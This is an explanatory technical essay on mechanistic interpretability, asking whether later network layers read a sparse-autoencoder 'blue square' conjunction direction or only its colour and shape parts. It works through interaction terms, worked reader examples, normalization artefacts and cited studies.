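# Whether Later Layers of a Neural Network Read a Conjunction Direction or Only Its Parts

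## Directions, features and the question of what later layers read

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs by breaking the networks into parts and working out what each part does. With language models, they often start from the activations, the lists of numbers a network computes between input and output, and look for simpler components that add up to them. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It often returns components that represent combinations, such as a single unit for "blue square" instead of separate units for "blue" and "square". Later layers may use the combination, or they may use only the colour and the shape. The existence of the unit does not show which they use, and understanding why requires some account of how the parts of a network pass information to each other.

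### The residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer carries a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far:

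x = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₖ

Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. The stream does no processing of its own, so "writing" to it means adding a vector. Each neuron in an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately) has a fixed output vector, and a neuron active at strength *a* adds *a* times that vector to the stream. This contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer adds a vector that cancels it.

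A later neuron "reads" an activation vector *x* by taking its dot product with the neuron's input weight vector *w*. The neuron then adds a constant (its bias) and applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. If an earlier layer has stored a quantity along a direction *d*, that quantity affects the neuron's input in proportion to w · d. If *w* is perpendicular to *d*, the quantity has no effect on the input. Because the dot product is linear, w · (u + v) equals w · u plus w · v, so the neuron receives only the sum, which doesn't identify the vectors that went into it.

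Attention heads, which move information between token positions, read the stream through three maps. The query map produces a vector at the current position, the key map produces one at each position the head can attend to, and the dot products of the query with the keys determine how much attention each position gets. The value map determines what information the head picks up from those positions, and an output matrix writes the result into the stream at the current position. A direction can affect where a head attends without affecting what information it moves, or the reverse. Elhage and colleagues noted that heads often work in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so each head reads a small part of the stream. They also set aside layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer. Most of it can be folded into the neighbouring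 weights, but a scaling factor that varies with the input remains, so the dot-product description holds only up to that factor.

Neurons and attention heads count as *readers* here, as does any learned feature that takes a dot product with the residual stream.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because you could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and the network would behave identically. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the view that each feature of the input (a colour, a grammatical number, a topic) has its own direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

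A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, because anything that reads one feature's direction also picks up a weak signal from other active features whose directions overlap with it. Interference is less of a problem when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together and a nonlinearity can filter out small disturbances. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it began to store the others as well, in directions that were not all perpendicular. Methods that find at most one direction per dimension, such as principal component analysis, cannot recover all the feature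 directions in such a network.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) can, at least in principle. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used it to approximate each activation as

x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is a direction of unit length, *b* is a constant vector, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of unit *i*. An encoder computes the strengths, by taking a dot product of the activation with a learned vector for each unit, adding a bias and applying a ReLU. A decoder, whose columns are the directions dᵢ, adds the pieces back together. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

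‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the squared error between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active units and so favours reconstructions that use few of them. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Bricken and colleagues used this method on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer's MLP, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units. It also works on the residual stream.

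Neither term of the loss depends on what the network does next with the activation. Bricken and colleagues noted this and saw it as an advantage. Because training had not used the directions' downstream effects, they could use those effects afterwards to check the units they had found. They took no position on whether networks are fundamentally composed of such features or whether the features are only a convenient description after the fact.

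The field's vocabulary has since come to reflect that gap. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that many researchers now call the units of a dictionary *latents*, because "feature" had come to mean several different things. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a more precise reason, which is that an analysis has to establish that a latent matches one of the model's features. In this usage, a latent is a learned pair of vectors, one that detects and one that writes, while a feature belongs to the network itself.

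### Four objects

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Apollo Research, 2025) gives the clearest example of a mismatch between the latents a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns and the features later layers read. Suppose a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles at some layer, and later layers read colour and shape independently. Ideally, the SAE's dictionary would contain latents for "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two active for any object (the *product representation*). But an SAE with four latents will tend to learn one latent for each kind of object, with only one active at a time (the *composed representation*).

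A small example shows why the sparsity penalty favors the composed dictionary. Suppose the four attributes have perpendicular directions of length one, so that, ignoring biases, the activation for a blue square is blue + square. The product dictionary reconstructs this activation exactly with two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. The composed dictionary has a latent that points along the diagonal between blue and square, so it can reconstruct the activation exactly with that latent alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both dictionaries have four latents and no reconstruction error, so the penalty is the only basis for choosing between them. Apollo Research doubted that adjusting the penalty's weight would help, since the composed dictionary is sparser at any setting.

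A latent that fires when two or more simpler features occur together is called a *composite latent*. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the formation of such latents "feature composition" and treats it as a general distortion that sparsity produces when features naturally co-occur. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) produced the effect on synthetic data and suggested that a latent for the word "the" in mathematical text might be an example in language.

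SAEs do not always learn combinations. The Apollo Research writers gave a counterexample in the discussion under their post. If an activation contains several active features from each of two families, the pairs outnumber the single features. Three from each family make nine pairs but only six single features, so a well-tuned SAE will learn the single features. But the writers added that the network may not use this sparser dictionary either, since the pairs might be more convenient for later layers to compute with. The number of active latents measures how compactly the activations can be described, but it does not show what later layers read.

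*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains a classical result on dictionary learning: if the underlying codes are exactly sparse and the features appear in sufficiently varied combinations, the data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its entries. Network activations do not meet these conditions because their features co-occur, so the result does not guarantee that the method will find the right dictionary. The four objects are an extreme case, since no colour ever appears without a shape.

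### Features of the activations and features of the model

Apollo Research drew a general distinction from examples like this one. *Features of the activations* are whatever best exposes the statistical structure of a layer's activations. One way to define them precisely is by the shortest description of the data. *Features of the model* are the components the network itself uses in its computation. To find these, Apollo proposes choosing the decomposition that makes the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible, with features as nodes and as few edges as possible between them.

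The directions along which activations vary can differ from the direction that later weights read, and this can be checked by hand in a small network. In another of Apollo Research's examples, a layer of ten neurons takes in a number *x*, and the network has learned to combine their outputs into an approximation of x². The output weights read a single direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron activations, so the nine directions perpendicular to it have no effect on the output. The activations vary along some of those nine directions too, and an SAE trained on them cannot identify which direction the output weights read, although inspecting the weights shows it immediately.

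Several readers of the post thought its title too strong. One argued that it should be possible to notice from a single layer that the space of objects factors into colours and shapes. The reply was that this is possible, but that factored structure in the activations does not show that the network uses it. Another commenter called the choice between "red square" and "red" plus "square" moot, arguing that a network does not use human concepts and that the combined effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later features should match the effect of "red".

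The second objection has some merit. A latent for every combination preserves all the information about colour and shape, and a researcher can recover the effect of "red" by comparing objects that share a shape. But that comparison already relies on the later layers, and only they can show whether "red" has the same effect for squares and circles. The Apollo Research reply made much the same point, arguing that the network's raw neurons also contain all the information, more faithfully than any SAE, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop looking for the right decomposition.

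A code for conjunctions and a code for their parts allow different computations. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, considered a code with one neuron for each pair of colour and shape. A later neuron can use a linear function of that code to respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. It cannot do this with separate colour and shape neurons, because the two pairs of objects contain the same four attributes, so any weighted sum of those neurons has the same total over each pair. Olah also warned, in the opposite direction to Apollo Research, that a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to activations, would easily find "red" in the pair code, although the code has no unit for red. Being able to extract a quantity from an activation is therefore weak evidence that the network represents it separately.

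### The question, and what hangs on it

Given a latent for "blue square", then, do later layers use its direction, or only "blue" and "square"?

A large dot product between a later neuron's weights and the latent's direction does not show that the neuron reads the conjunction. In the perpendicular example, a neuron that reads only "blue" has a dot product of about 0.71 with the "blue square" direction, because that direction is partly made of blue. Even a neuron that fires only for blue squares may be reading only the parts. For example, a neuron could have a weight of 1 on "blue", a weight of 1 on "square" and a bias of −1. Its total is 1 for a blue square, 0 for a blue circle or a red square, and −1 for a red circle, so the ReLU outputs 0 for everything but the blue square. This neuron computes the conjunction itself from two separate inputs, yet its weight vector points exactly along the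 composite latent's direction. A usable criterion has to test whether a blue square's activation contains anything beyond blue plus square, and whether a later neuron responds to it.

The answer matters because researchers use latents to explain how networks work. For example, they draw circuits, which are diagrams that show which features drive others. If later layers read only colour, a diagram built on composite latents shows separate connections from "blue square" and "blue circle" to the same reader, even though the network has a single mechanism for blue. The diagram can still predict the reader's activity on all four objects, but it overstates the number of mechanisms. It also doesn't predict the response to a blue triangle, which a mechanism for blue would treat like any other blue object.

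Ablation, in which a researcher deletes a latent's contribution and observes how the output changes, can attribute to a combination effects that come from its parts. Deleting "blue square" from the activation of a blue square also removes "blue" and "square", so the network's answers about that object would suffer whether or not any later layer had used the combination. Steering, which adds a latent's direction to the activations to change behaviour, has the same weakness. Adding "blue square" raises the input of every reader of "blue" and every reader of "square", so an output that shifts to blue squares fits both hypotheses. The SAE's linear decoder also doesn't guarantee that effects on behaviour add up as the vectors do, because later computation can make the effects of two latents reinforce or suppress each other. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026)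 makes this point about latents in general.

Someone who only wants to know whether a blue square is present can use the composite latent as a detector, even if they are wrong about what later layers read. Apollo Research was wary even of this use, because features without a clean causal relation to the network's structure might mislead the people who monitor it. The problem is more direct for the three uses above, since each depends on a claim about what the network does with the direction after writing it.

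## What it would mean to read a conjunction beyond its parts

A later layer reads "blue square" itself if the activation of a blue square contains something beyond the contributions of blue and of square, and if the reader's input changes with that extra content. Four average activations and the reader's weight vector are enough to define the extra content and its effect on the input.

### The interaction term

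Take two binary features. Let *a* be 1 for blue objects and 0 for red ones, and let *b* be 1 for squares and 0 for circles. Write h(a, b) for the average activation at some layer over all inputs with those two values, so that h(1, 0) is the average for blue circles. The four averages always fit the formula

h(a, b) = h₀ + a u + b v + ab w

with the vectors

h₀ = h(0, 0), u = h(1, 0) − h(0, 0), v = h(0, 1) − h(0, 0)

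w = h(1, 1) − h(1, 0) − h(0, 1) + h(0, 0)

The baseline h₀ is the average for red circles, u is the change from red to blue among circles, and v is the change from circle to square among red objects. Since ab is 1 only for blue squares, w appears in only one of the four averages. It equals the difference between the average for blue squares and h₀ + u + v, the value predicted from the other three averages.

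The formula is an identity and assumes nothing about the network. An additive code is the special case w = 0. If each of the four attributes has its own direction and each activation is the sum of the directions for the attributes present, then w is (blue + square) − (blue + circle) − (red + square) + (red + circle), which is zero. A sparse autoencoder may still learn a "blue square" latent from such activations, for the sparsity reasons given earlier, so the latent's existence is no evidence about w.

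Going from red to blue changes the average by u among circles and by u + w among squares. A nonzero w therefore also means that the direction for "blue" depends on the shape.

Statisticians know w as the interaction term of a two-way analysis of variance, and several groups have applied it to neural networks. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023), on models that embed images and text together, gave the purely additive case a name, "decomposable embeddings". *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) takes the interaction's share of the explained variance as a test of whether the effects of a task and of a token simply add. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) codes the two features as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1:

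h = μ + a A + b B + ab I

Here μ is the average of all four objects, I equals w/4, and A equals u/2 + w/4. The direction for the first feature is 2(A − I) = u when the second is off and 2(A + I) = u + w when it is on. The paper measures the interaction by its share of the squared lengths, ‖I‖² / (‖A‖² + ‖B‖² + ‖I‖²). For entity binding, where a model must track which property belongs to which thing, the share rose from 9–22 percent at shallow depth to 49–82 percent in the middle of the network. For syntax it stayed below 10 percent at every depth sampled. The dot product of the first feature's two directions is 4(‖A‖² − ‖I‖²), so at a share of 82 percent they point more than 90 degrees apart, and no single direction represents the feature in both contexts.

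An average can also pick up things that have little to do with the conjunction. If the blue squares in a dataset tend to be large and the other objects do not, some of the "large" direction ends up in w. Sampling noise also adds to w. Anyone measuring w has to vary the two features while holding the rest of the input fixed, or at least ensure that the rest varies in the same way across all four combinations.

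### The conjunction remainder

A nonzero w need not point in a new direction. Provided that u and v are not parallel, w splits in exactly one way into

w = α u + β v + w⊥

where w⊥ is perpendicular to both u and v. The numbers α and β describe an interaction that runs along the directions of the parts. With α = −0.2 and the other terms zero, for example, blue squares are simply a little less blue than blue circles. The vector w⊥ is the *conjunction remainder*, the part of the interaction outside the span of the components' directions.

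Now consider a reader with input weights r. Before its bias and nonlinearity, it receives

r · h(a, b) = r · h₀ + a (r · u) + b (r · v) + ab (r · w)

The reader's input depends on the conjunction itself only through the last term. If r · w is zero, the input is a baseline plus a fixed amount for blue plus a fixed amount for square, whatever the activations contain. Substituting the split gives r · w = α (r · u) + β (r · v) + r · w⊥. If the reader is insensitive to both parts, r · u and r · v are zero, so r · w = r · w⊥. Its input is then the same for three of the objects and differs by r · w⊥ for the blue square. If the remainder is zero, the input is the same for all four objects, and no threshold lets the reader pick out the blue square.

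The part of w inside the span can still affect a reader. Suppose α = β = −1 and there is no remainder. The average for blue squares is then back at the baseline, so a reader with r · u = r · v = 1 receives, on average, 1 above its baseline when exactly one feature is present and 0 when neither or both are. This is the exclusive-or of the two features, which a single linear threshold cannot compute from an additive code. The reader uses an interaction, but along the same directions that carry blue and square. The interaction has a direction of its own only if the remainder is nonzero, whereas r · w determines whether it reaches the reader.

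Both u and v depend on which object serves as the baseline. If blue is instead coded as 0 and red as 1, w changes sign and v becomes v + w. A nonzero remainder stays nonzero, but its length may change, and a reader that was insensitive to "square" under one coding may be sensitive to it under another. When a feature can be absent, its absence is a natural baseline, but colours and shapes have no such default, because red is not the absence of blue. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* makes the related point that the origin of text embeddings does not correspond to the empty string and has no universal meaning. A claim about a remainder should therefore include the baseline.

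Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured the two parts of the interaction in six language models. They used word forms such as "walk" and grammatical classes such as noun and verb in place of colours and shapes, and split each average activation into a word effect, a class effect and an interaction. To keep noise out of the sizes, they did this separately on two halves of the data and took the dot product of the two estimates, so that only what the halves shared would count. The interaction was almost absent at the embedding layer. For nouns and verbs, it grew with depth to between 10 and 24 percent of the total, while the class effect reached only 4 to 8 percent.

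At the deepest layer, between 11 and 24 percent of this interaction lay inside the span of the word and class effects. For grammatical role (the same noun as subject or as object), between 7 and 18 percent did. These overlaps were several times larger than chance, but more than three quarters of the interaction still lay outside the span, so real models do contain large remainders. The span in this measurement also contains the directions of all the words together, which makes it much larger than the span of u and v for a single word.

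Houghton and colleagues then removed the word effect and the shared class direction from the activations, and trained a separate probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. The probes were right 90 to 94 percent of the time. This accuracy is less informative than it may seem, because with two classes, centring forces a word's two interaction vectors to be exact opposites. Any reliable interaction will therefore let a probe trained on that word separate its classes.

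None of this involves a reader, and a network can form an interaction even when nothing requires one. In another experiment, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages. In some of these languages, the scores that determined the next token had no interaction between words and classes. Networks with ReLU units still formed one. It was small, with a median share of about half a percent in the widest networks, but it was distinguishable from zero in 45 percent of runs, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Linear networks cannot do this, because a linear map of additive inputs is additive. Something similar could happen whenever one neuron or attention head helps to write both features, since its contribution to "blue" will change a little when "square" is also present.

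### Two readers with the same outputs

Suppose the baseline adds nothing to either reader's input, and each reader outputs the amount by which its input exceeds a threshold, or zero if the input doesn't exceed it.

- Reader A has r · u = r · v = 1, r · w = 0 and a threshold of 1.
- Reader B has r · u = r · v = 0, r · w = 1 and a threshold of 0.

Three dimensions are enough to realize both. Let h₀ be the origin and let u, v and w be the three coordinate axes, so that A has weights (1, 1, 0) and B has weights (0, 0, 1). The remainder of w is then w itself.

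| Activation | Input to A | Output of A | Input to B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle: h₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle: h₀ + u | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square: h₀ + v | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square: h₀ + u + v + w | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square with w removed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle with w added | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both readers output 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the four natural inputs, so no amount of data on when they fire for those inputs can distinguish them, but the interventions in the last two rows can. Removing w from a blue square stops B from firing and leaves A unchanged. Adding w to a blue circle makes B fire, although there is no square, and again leaves A unchanged. The results differ because reader A computes the conjunction from the two parts, while reader B reads a conjunction that an earlier layer has stored.

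The usual measurements on a composite latent would miss this difference or even reverse it. A latent for "blue square" would point along u + v + w. Scaled to unit length, that direction has a dot product of about 1.15 with A's weights and 0.58 with B's, so A appears more strongly connected even though it ignores the stored conjunction. Deleting the latent's whole contribution from a blue square stops both readers from responding, so that test doesn't distinguish them.

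Classifying a reader takes both edits, because some readers need the parts as well as the conjunction. A reader with r · u = r · v = r · w = 1 and a threshold of 2 also outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. Removing w from the blue square reduces this reader's output to 0, as it does for B, so the stored conjunction is necessary. But it is not sufficient, because adding w to a blue circle only raises the reader's input to 2, and the output stays at 0.

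The same three-dimensional example shows that the size of an interaction is a poor guide to its importance. The vectors u, v and w all have length 1. By the measure in *Shared relations, specific choices*, the interaction accounts for only one eleventh of the total, or about 9 percent, because the −1 and +1 coding assigns much of w to the main effects. Yet Reader B depends completely on w. A share below 10 percent, like the one for syntax, is therefore compatible with a stored conjunction whose vector is the same length as the vectors for its parts.

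Later layers can also fail to read an interaction that is large and orderly. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models prompts about a meeting scheduled between, say, January and March, then said that this was the same length of time as between May and a month the model had to supply. The answer depends on three months, A, B and C, so the decomposition has three pairwise interactions and a three-way one. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, all three pairwise interactions had a clear structure, each arranged by the difference between its two months. Of these differences, a model needs only the one between A and B to answer. Subtracting the interaction of A and B from the activation at the final token sharply reduced accuracy around layers 15 to 17. Subtracting either of the other two pairwise interactions barely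 changed accuracy at any layer.

Control prompts suggested that the unused structure, the arrangement by differences, may appear merely because the two months occur together. For these two interactions, w is nonzero but nothing important for this task reads it, though other tasks might use it. From about layer 18, however, the model did use the three-way interaction. When Arora and colleagues kept only that term and the overall mean, discarding every effect of the individual months, the model answered better than it did with its full activation. Its late layers evidently do not need the separate months at that position, as one would expect if their readers were closer to B than to A. However, the edit kept or removed whole interaction terms, including any part of them that lies along the directions of the months.

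### A false positive from normalization

So far we have treated the reader's input as a dot product with the residual stream. But the model rescales the stream before each layer by a factor that depends on the whole activation, including which features are present. Measuring w after this step can therefore give a nonzero value even when the stream is exactly additive.

To see this, let h₀, u and v be perpendicular vectors of length 1, with w = 0, and divide each activation by its length. The four lengths are 1, √2, √2 and √3. Computing the interaction from the rescaled vectors gives

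w′ = 0.163 h₀ − 0.130 u − 0.130 v

The blue square has the longest activation, so the division shrinks its parts the most. w′ is still a combination of the baseline and the parts, so it adds no new direction. But if we leave out the baseline and compare w′ only with the rescaled changes for blue and for square, about 4 percent of its squared length falls outside their span and looks like a remainder.

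A reader with weights of 1 along h₀ and 0.414 along each of u and v can even use it. After rescaling, the reader's input is 1 for the red circle, 1 for the blue circle, 1 for the red square and 1.056 for the blue square. With a threshold of 1, it fires only for blue squares. On the rescaled vectors, it looks just like reader B, responding to the pair but to neither part alone, although no earlier layer has stored a conjunction. The scaling step and the reader together compute the conjunction from the baseline and the parts, so this reader belongs with A.

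Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, proved that layer normalization is a nonlinear operation and showed how to compute exclusive-or using only linear maps and normalization. Their construction rotates the four points by 45 degrees and flattens them onto a horizontal line at height 0.5. The two points with equal features land on the same spot in the middle, and the other two land on either side. Scaling every point to length 1 then raises the middle spot to height 1 but the outer points only to about 0.58, so the two classes can be separated by height. This requires a fixed component, here the offset of 0.5 and in the example above h₀, whose size after scaling depends on the features. Ni and colleagues also proved that networks built only from linear layers and layer normalization, three neurons wide, can fit any assignment of labels to *m* points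 with a number of normalization layers proportional to *m*. RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalization, does not subtract the mean, but it keeps the scaling, which is what matters here.

The remedy is to measure w in the residual stream before normalization, or to check whether w′ has a component outside the span of h₀, u and v. Dividing a vector by a number cannot take it out of a span, so a component outside it is evidence of something stored. With full layer normalization, the same mean-subtraction and learned gains must first be applied to the three vectors. When the vectors are averages over varied inputs, normalization keeps w′ only approximately within the span. The problem is also smaller in practice than in the example, where two features make up most of the activation. If the baseline's squared length is 100 times that of each part, the interaction shrinks blue and square by about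 half a percent, compared with 18 percent when all three have the same length.

### Whether the question is moot

Before calling the choice between "red square" and "red" plus "square" moot, the commenter under Apollo Research's post made the milder point that even if a dictionary breaks activations down differently than the model does, a researcher may be able to piece together the model's own features from its later computations. The authors replied that doing this is the whole purpose of a decomposition, and that anyone who needs those computations has conceded that the activations alone are not enough.

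The commenter went further, arguing that because every red thing is either a red square or a red circle, the attributions through those two latents should together give the same result as the attribution through "red". On this view, one set of units may give a tidier graph, but neither misrepresents the network. The commenter would gladly have given up knowing the exact structure if sparse autoencoders captured all the concepts in a form people could understand.

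The interaction formula lets one check the commenter's argument, here for blue. A linear attribution is the strength with which something writes to the stream, multiplied by the dot product of its write direction with the reader's weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses this definition for the parts of weight matrices and averages the result over a corpus. For squares, the effect of being blue instead of red on a reader's input is r · u + r · w. For circles it is r · u. If a fraction *p* of the blue objects are squares, the average is

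r · u + p (r · w)

When w is zero, or when the reader's weights are perpendicular to it, both effects equal r · u, and so does their average for every value of *p*. The commenter is right in this case. For reader A, blue has an effect of 1 with either shape, and one can convert freely between composite latents and separate ones. The choice between them still affects the size of the description. With ten colours and ten shapes, a reader of blue has one connection in a graph of separate attributes and ten in a graph of combinations.

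The argument fails for reader B. Blue adds 1 to B's input in a square and 0 in a circle, so its average effect is *p*. That average is 0.5 in a dataset with equal numbers of blue squares and blue circles, and 0.9 in one with nine blue squares to every blue circle, even though the network is the same in both. Neither figure is correct for any single object. Separate effects for the four attributes also can't reproduce B's input. If all four objects are equally common, the best additive fit predicts 0.75 for the blue square, 0.25 for the blue circle and the red square, and −0.25 for the red circle, so it is off by 0.25 for every object. The sum argument therefore assumes that later layers read only the parts, which is the question at issue.

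The formula also supports the reply, with a qualification. Activations alone can show that w is nonzero, and even that it has a remainder, but they cannot show whether anything reads w, because r · w depends on the reader's weights. But neither dictionary in the dispute has to be right. If a network contains readers of both kinds, the simplest description has one unit each for blue, square and w. The composite latent merges all three, and a dictionary of colours and shapes leaves out w.

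Another commenter thought that steering along a direction, or projecting it out, was more or less enough to tell whether a model uses a feature. Someone asked in reply how one would know the ideal behaviour after such an edit, and how one would distinguish the true feature from a direction that is merely close to it. The two readers show that this worry is justified for a composite latent. Editing w alone answers part of it, because we can work out in advance what each hypothesis predicts, and the predictions differ.

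All of this concerns a reader's input. If attribution means the effect on the output, the sum argument fails even for reader A, since removing blue lowers A's output by 1 for a square and by nothing for a circle. So additive effects on behaviour don't show that a network reads only the parts. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* proposes a measure of such effects, the SAE Additivity Residual. It keeps random subsets of the active latents and records the fraction of the variance in behaviour that a sum of individual latent effects leaves unexplained. For a blue square and a dictionary with separate latents for u, v and w, reader A fires only when the subset includes both u and v, which gives a residual of one third. Reader B, which reads the stored conjunction, fires whenever the subset includes w, so its effects are additive and its residual is zero. If a single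 composite latent replaces all three, both readers depend on that latent alone, and both residuals are zero.

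## Evidence from activations alone

The easiest way to look for a conjunction is to record a layer's activations and search them. A researcher can train a probe to pick out blue squares, or train a dictionary and look for a latent that fires on them. Neither method uses the weights of later layers. At best they can show that w is not zero, and many positive results don't show even that.

### Conjunctions a probe finds for free

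A linear probe takes the dot product of each activation with a fitted vector p and compares the score with a threshold. If the code is additive and p · u = p · v = 1, the four objects score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the same values that reader A received as inputs. A threshold of 1.5 picks out blue squares without error, and one of 0.5 picks out everything that is blue or square. Like reader A, the probe computes the conjunction from the parts, so its accuracy is no evidence about w.

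This depends on the features being clearly on or off. If blueness and squareness each vary evenly between 0 and 1, and an object counts as a blue square when both exceed 0.5, then blue squares fill one quarter of the range of possible objects, and no straight line separates that quarter from the rest. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that when a hyperplane separates each of two features by only a very small margin, even an additional MLP layer may fail to make their conjunction separable.

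They therefore used a stricter definition. A feature f, equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, is *ε-linearly represented* if some vector r, together with a constant, satisfies

|r · x − f(x)| < ε

for every input. The score has to land close to 0 or 1, and not merely on the correct side of a threshold.

For a conjunction, this definition tests for an interaction. In an additive code, the scores of the blue square and the red circle have the same sum as the scores of the blue circle and the red square. The correct answers add up to 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The four errors must account for this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. If every score is less than 0.25 away from the correct answer, w cannot be zero. Reporting only the probe's accuracy leaves out how close the scores are to the correct answers.

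### One layer that makes every conjunction readable

Hänni and colleagues then asked how many neurons a layer needs to make conjunctions readable in this strict sense. In their *universal AND* task, the layer receives m on/off inputs and has to represent the conjunction of every pair, m(m − 1)/2 in all. The inputs are *s-sparse*, meaning that at most s are on at once. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1) from inputs b₁ and b₂, so 1,000 inputs require 499,500 neurons.

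The alternative design shares neurons between pairs. Each of the layer's d neurons takes in a random subset of the inputs, which includes each input with probability log² m / √d. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it fires whenever at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read off "blue and square", one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both inputs are on, all of these neurons fire. If "blue" is on but "square" is off, a neuron fires only when its subset also contains another active input. This becomes rare as the layer gets wider, because few inputs are active and each has a small chance of being in the subset. Averaging over many neurons keeps the remaining error below ε.

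For a fixed s, the required width grows only as a power of log m, divided by ε². When the inputs are in superposition, the theorem gives a width that grows roughly as √m, although the paper's abstract gives m to the power 2/3. Neither growth rate gives a practical neuron count. The proof of the first result uses a width proportional to log⁸ m / ε². With natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1, log⁸ m is already about 5 million for 1,000 inputs, ten times as many neurons as the obvious design needs, so the construction saves neurons only for much larger m.

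Another theorem matters more here because it concerns a layer that nobody has designed or trained. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with input weights drawn from a normal distribution and zero biases also ε-linearly represents every pairwise conjunction of sparse inputs. The readout gives a positive weight to neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and a negative weight to the others. When only one input is on, the two groups have the same average output and cancel. When both are on, the first group has a higher average output than the second.

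In such a layer, the interaction between two inputs, with all the others off, depends on each neuron's weights g and k on them. If g and k have the same sign, the neuron's output for the pair is the sum of its outputs for the parts, so its entry in w is zero. If the signs differ, the entry is minus the smaller of |g| and |k|. About half of the neurons therefore contribute to w. In a wide layer with normally distributed weights, about 74 percent of w's squared length lies outside the span of u and v. An untrained layer thus gives every pair of inputs a large conjunction remainder, simply because its neurons are nonlinear.

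Stored conjunctions can still be useful. Hänni and colleagues also built deep networks in which each layer reads the conjunctions computed by the previous one, which lets a network of width d emulate much wider logical circuits. But they designed the later layers to read those conjunctions. The first layer makes the conjunction of every pair available whether or not the second layer uses any of them.

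### What a trained layer learns

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the universal AND task to see whether gradient descent would find the sparse design. Each network had one layer of ReLU neurons followed by a linear readout with one output per pair of inputs. The standard setting had 100 inputs, with exactly three on at a time, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs.

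The networks learned a different solution. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, one positive and one negative, in no apparent pattern. Typical weights were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their weights on those inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and the other inputs ignored, the neurons in each group produce the following outputs.

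| Inputs on | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the conjunction. Other weighted sums of the same neurons give any other logical function of the two inputs, including exclusive-or. Every neuron contributes to every pair. The network used this shared solution even when Newgas gave it one neuron for each pair. Such a layer has no "blue square" neuron, although it does have a "blue square" direction.

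When the inputs were less sparse, with ten or more of the 100 on, the networks often learned one of two cruder solutions, especially in layers with no more neurons than inputs. In some networks, each output was about 0.4 times the sum of its two inputs. This code is additive, with a score of about 0 when neither input is on, 0.4 when one is and 0.8 when both are, but a probe with a threshold of 0.6 would classify the conjunction perfectly. In others, the input weights stayed at their random starting values and training changed only the readout.

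Newgas included the readout as a stand-in for later layers that use many conjunctions at once, so these networks had readers by design. But in the second outcome, the layer's input weights kept their random values. It therefore produces the same activations as an untrained layer that nothing reads, and no analysis of those activations could tell the two apart.

### Exclusive-or probes in a language model

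Exclusive-or is a more demanding target for a probe than conjunction, because no threshold extracts it from an additive code. Suppose a probe puts every input with exactly one of two features above its threshold and all the others below. Averaging the scores then gives

p · h(1, 0) + p · h(0, 1) > p · h(1, 1) + p · h(0, 0)

which means that p · w is negative. A perfect exclusive-or probe therefore does prove that w is not zero.

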